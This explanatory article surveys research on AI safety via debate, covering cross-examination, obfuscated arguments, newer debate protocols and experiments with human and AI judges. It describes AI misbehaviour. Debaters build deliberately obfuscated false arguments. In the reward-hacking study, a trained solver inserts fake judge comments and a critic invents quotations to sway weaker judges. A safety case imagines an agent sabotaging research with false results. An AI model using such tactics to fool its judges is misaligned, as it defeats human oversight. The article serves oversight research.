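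### Shifting meanings and cross-examination

The structured rounds gave liars a new opportunity, because each round separated a claim from its context. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports her total with two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine on its own, and only someone who sees both will notice that she counted 5 twice.

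Bob could simply object to the word "between", but in the physics debates nearly every phrase had several reasonable meanings, and debaters had only about 250 characters to explain theirs. "The iceberg" could mean the ice with its trapped air or the ice alone, and one dishonest argument relied on both meanings. The honest debater could not demand perfect precision, because honest statements were ambiguous too.

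The team responded with cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from the moment she made her claim, before she knew which part he would dispute. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, he disputes the claim that there are two primes in that range. If it says yes, he disputes the step from the two subtotals to the total, because the ranges overlap. If different copies give different answers, he quotes the contradiction to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

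Barnes had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but no one could list them all. She told Filan that Chelsea Voss came up with the better idea of asking a version of the debater without the later knowledge. This is easy with a language model, because one can delete the later messages and ask again. For human debaters, the team proposed either going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, or having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answer.

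Cross-examination also expanded the class of problems that debate can solve in theory. Irving and colleagues had reached PSPACE with the original rules, under which the judge reads the whole exchange, so the debaters cannot commit to anything too large to describe in it. With cross-examination, Alice's copies act like an enormous table of fixed answers in which Bob can look up any entry. The team proved that this extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long.

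The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes expected the second assumption to hold if both debaters were copies of one model and shared its internal activity. Another worry was that cross-examination rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponent while agreeing with their own copies. The team suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, which would undermine the original hope that debaters tell the truth at equilibrium.

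### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination catches liars who change their argument, but a liar can also stick to a single argument whose flaw nobody can find. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from pipes. As the honest debater, she could argue that the liar's answer would make perpetual motion possible, but she could not find the mistake in the liar's argument from Bernoulli's principle.

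In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix for it. They illustrated it with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two very large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater also gives a proof that the test is reliable.

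The liar says no, and supports this by picking some number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could find a factor by narrowing the range about a thousand times. Nobody knew a practical way to factor the number, so the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

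The liar can also claim that the honest debater's proof contains an error. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and a critic who cannot point to a specific error. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost every step of the flawed argument will pass too.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. A judge could probably learn that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the critic's failure to find one counts in the proof's favour. They were more worried about the physics questions, because honest arguments there could also be long and depend on many steps. Two honest arguments that they had written out less than halfway already had around 30 statements each. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether something was about 100% or 96% likely. A judge would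 often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such points.

The evidence that this happens in general is weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had made up some flawed arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce more. She was pessimistic, but did not think others should necessarily be convinced.

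If the problem is real, it removes most of debate's theoretical gain. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if honest debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only on problems in MA, the class in which a fast randomised check can verify a solution of manageable length. For those problems, a debater could just as well write out the whole argument for someone to check. Debate could still establish conclusions from larger arguments if they were robust, meaning that they would fail only if many steps were wrong. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

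They traced the difficulty to how experts know things. A physicist may have learned from many problems that reasoning about energy usually works better than reasoning about forces. To justify this to a layperson, a debater would have to go back over all those problems. Christiano had begun working on a different method for this kind of knowledge. It aims to turn what a model learns from its data into something people can inspect.

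Amplification has a similar problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The resulting wrong answer can look just like a right answer built from good subquestions, and Barnes pointed out that one cannot always tell them apart without unpacking the entire tree.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Google DeepMind, which Irving had joined, produced the first theoretical reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). In this version of debate, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant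 as the argument gets longer.

People do not always give the same judgment, so in a second version Alice predicts how likely they are to agree with a step. Suppose she is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she thinks there is a three-quarters chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, several people assess the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them call it clearly flawed. This version assumes that small errors in these estimates have only a limited effect on the final answer, and it needs more human judgments the larger that effect can be.

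Both versions require a complete argument that people could check, and that argument may be far too long to write. A model might have learned a shortcut from its whole training set that no one can justify in a few pages. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows that saving work in the obvious way, by expanding only the part of the argument that Bob disputes, brings back the old problem in which Alice can make many claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which.

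One possible countermeasure for factoring is for Bob to multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has factors. If she says no, he can show them. But Bob must be able to invent similar problems whose answers he knows, and for some problems that is as hard as solving them. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need.

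### Prover-estimator debate

A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol that no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward that grows with the size of the error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

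Suppose Alice again claims that a huge composite number is prime. She divides the range where its smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. The interval Alice picks probably contains no factor, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that interval into ten again, he will be off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore earns very little, and Bob doesn't have to factor anything.

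The proof shows that an honest Alice can secure a positive reward against any Bob, provided that she can answer her own subclaims and that her way of splitting the problem is stable. A split is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. A dishonest Alice can gain little on average against a Bob who uses only somewhat more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable. Debate therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to keep false answers from winning.

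The drawback is that Alice may lose when she is right. If her argument has many steps that must all be correct, slight doubts about each step are enough for Bob to doubt the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered this reasonable for arguments that rest on imprecise human judgment. They suggested that a computer proof checker could instead verify mathematical claims, which do depend on every step.

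Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists for any given Alice, but the proof constructs him using the right answers, so training would have to find him another way. Three additional authors found an error in the first version's definition of stability and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

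Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that presented the protocol. She praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions.

### The instance-optimal protocol

Two of the researchers who corrected the error also led the design of a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). After Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

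Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and gives 66 as examples. If most do not support it, at least 17 of the 66 must be false examples, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If she had given only 50, one false example would be enough to change the majority, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. The table extends this to arguments in which each subclaim splits into 99 more, three levels deep.

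| What the conclusion requires | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Debates needed to catch a lie, on average at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 subclaims are true, and Alice says 66 are | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | about 59 |
| Most of 99 subclaims are true, and Alice says 50 are | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims are true | 1 of 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure is also the number of statements at the bottom of the tree, so for a chain of this kind debate is no more efficient than checking every statement. The RSA argument is such a chain, because a single factor anywhere refutes it. Bob can reject it as too sensitive without knowing any of the factors. But he could just as easily reject a correct argument of the same form, and the long honest arguments about physics might have been rejected this way.

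The new protocol covers the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. Repeated debates expose a false answer with high probability on each question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expected this to make training more stable. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim and find a stable way to split the problem.

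They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on any given problem if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. With d levels of subclaims, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d, the same rate as in their own protocol. Other results in complexity theory avoid such limits by using the code of the program that does the checking, but Li and colleagues thought it implausible that this could be done with a person.

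## Later experiments with human and AI judges

All of these protocols end with a human judgment, and in 2022 researchers outside OpenAI began controlled tests of how often such judgments are right. Irving continued to work on debate at Google DeepMind and, by 2025, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Samuel Bowman's group at New York University made debate between AI systems, judged by a human, its main approach to scalable oversight. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman traced the idea to work by Irving, Christiano, Amodei, Askell and Barnes.

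### Debates about a hidden text

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two studies in 2022, in which people argued for right and wrong answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one round of argument nor two significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to the review of this work in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

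In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with questions from the same collection. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of several thousand words. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

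As a comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers, chosen by coin flip. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, where the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the system learns only to sound right. Judges were correct in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

Judges gave about two dozen wrong verdicts in the debates. In 46% of these cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. In consultancy, the most common problem was that judges could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expected more skilful advisers to make debate better and consultancy worse, though they noted that dishonest debaters would improve too. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least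 95% sure of a verdict in a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano had thought that some disputes would require 99% confidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and lied unconvincingly. Judges were correct more often when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so this result is weak evidence about debate between competent deceivers.

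In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) strengthened AI debaters' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debate now helped both human and AI judges.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
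| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. This supports the 2018 paper's central claim for this task, since persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. However, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael pointed out that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. That explains the consultancy figures, since a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right exactly half the time.

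In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael repeated the comparison with a judge they had trained to be less gullible. Training the debaters still improved the judge's accuracy, but training the consultants did not. Most of debate's advantage disappeared when the judge heard from two separate consultants, so much of the benefit may come from hearing a second adviser, even if the advisers never answer each other.

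### When the judge can see everything

A debater can quote the right sentence from a hidden story to give the judge a fact that the judge could not otherwise learn. But a very capable AI system would also reason better than its supervisors, and a quotation cannot make up for that difference. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. A text was hidden from the judge in three of the tasks, but nothing was hidden in the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Language models played every role, and the judges were usually weaker than the debaters.

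Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this may only show that debate does less harm than a bad adviser. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a text hidden from the judge, and even there it did not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, it helped a little or not at all.

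In another version of the experiment, the AI adviser chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge agreed with the adviser just as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. This result is more encouraging because a system in training would choose its own answers, and consultancy would reward its wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

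### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who already had relevant opinions, unlike the people who judged debates about unfamiliar stories. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy on such aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants began with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one.

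In five experiments with 507 people in total, participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three arguments of up to 100 words each. Nobody had access to a hidden text.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
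| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The group that read a debate on its own question happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could have come from people changing their minds at random. Its final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing, since the group had only roughly 90 people. Scores also rose in the other debate conditions, which makes a real benefit more likely, but the judges remained far from reliable.

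The two voting results come from a reanalysis of the same answers, not from separate experiments. Their size is about what would be expected by calculation, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

People were more often correct when they were confident. Of the verdicts they gave with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all verdicts. Only about a quarter of verdicts reached that level of confidence.

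AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggested that the larger models learned little from the debates because they already knew most of the facts. They then instructed the judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Some models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. The researchers had also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so it is unclear whether the experiment measured persuasion or obedience.

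When a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels also mixed personas, so the variety of models may not explain the difference.

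Arguments can also influence people for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which rhetorical style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

### From better verdicts to better models

Debate is meant as a training method, so a judge's verdicts matter mainly as rewards. In his 2024 talk, Michael said experiments had shown that debate made judges more accurate, but not yet that it made models more accurate. He said closing this gap might take as much investment as companies already put into training on human ratings.

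In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate gives better rewards. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree and both sides could win, this was closer to a second opinion than to a zero-sum debate. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

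The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is useful in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

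In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. One of these judges did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable.

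The whole benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed nothing. The result therefore supports asking for one independent criticism, but not the 2018 argument that many rounds let a judge settle much harder questions.

#### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported the first evidence that training with debate makes reward hacking less severe. Reward hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model judged whether the final answers were right, and its votes determined the trained model's reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

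In the version without debate, the solver, Alice, earned increasing rewards while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who argued that Alice's solution was wrong and won whatever share of the judge's votes she lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the correct answers. Adding Bob raised the peak by only about two points, but it also kept her accuracy near that peak. This matters more on questions with no answer key, where developers cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall and training should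 stop.

Bob did not become honest. He was told to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only for attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob routinely invented quotations or accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Extra rounds may therefore help in training, even though they added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

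In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote at such length that he won nearly every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues thought that hacking the judge was "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. In similar work from that period, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues attributed the difference in results partly to the easier problems in that study, which left the model little to learn.

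Another test showed a large gap between knowing the truth and being able to demonstrate it. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he made only slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for him to learn what worked. The experiment used no human judges and only questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether debate training would help on the questions where people most need it.

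### How to design human studies

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes objected to the way most researchers test debate. She argued that showing debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She called instead for well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and for a standard such as getting the right answer "with very high reliability".

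Irving agreed. He said that her experiments at OpenAI had met a higher standard than some later ones, and that later studies had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. A debate of three short rounds about a story leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. On average, the human judges in the later experiments also fell short of the OpenAI team's 90% target, although the better half of the judges at New York University reached it.

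A baseline is still useful because it measures how much of the judges' success is due to the debate, which a high standard cannot do. Judges who reach 90% might have done nearly as well with one adviser or none. A study could in principle include a baseline and meet a high standard, but it would need many hours from skilled people in every condition.

A different objection is that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed comparing the scores that an AI system earns for truthful and deceptive answers. This is closer to Irving and Askell's question of whether the winning strategy is honest. Even if a judge is right most of the time, a debater may still be able to earn a higher score by lying in some cases.

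### Human judgment in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The case consists of four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means being honest most of the time, continued training keeps the agent honest after deployment, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

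The second part depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but the agent would learn to exploit a consistent bias. A developer would therefore have to show that systematic errors are small, both in people's judgments and in the model that imitates those judgments during training. The authors, who included Irving, suggested trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts, but acknowledged that success there might not carry over to other questions. They also did not know how small the errors would have to be.

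They expected good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. Better tools, a better choice of judges, and rules that let debaters block claims people tend to misjudge might all help. The sketch excludes questions of value, partly because they expected less moral and emotional bias in technical research. But Irving gave an example of bias in this field in his 2025 exchange on the prover-estimator post. He said that many organisations plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, and that people like to believe a new safety scheme will work.
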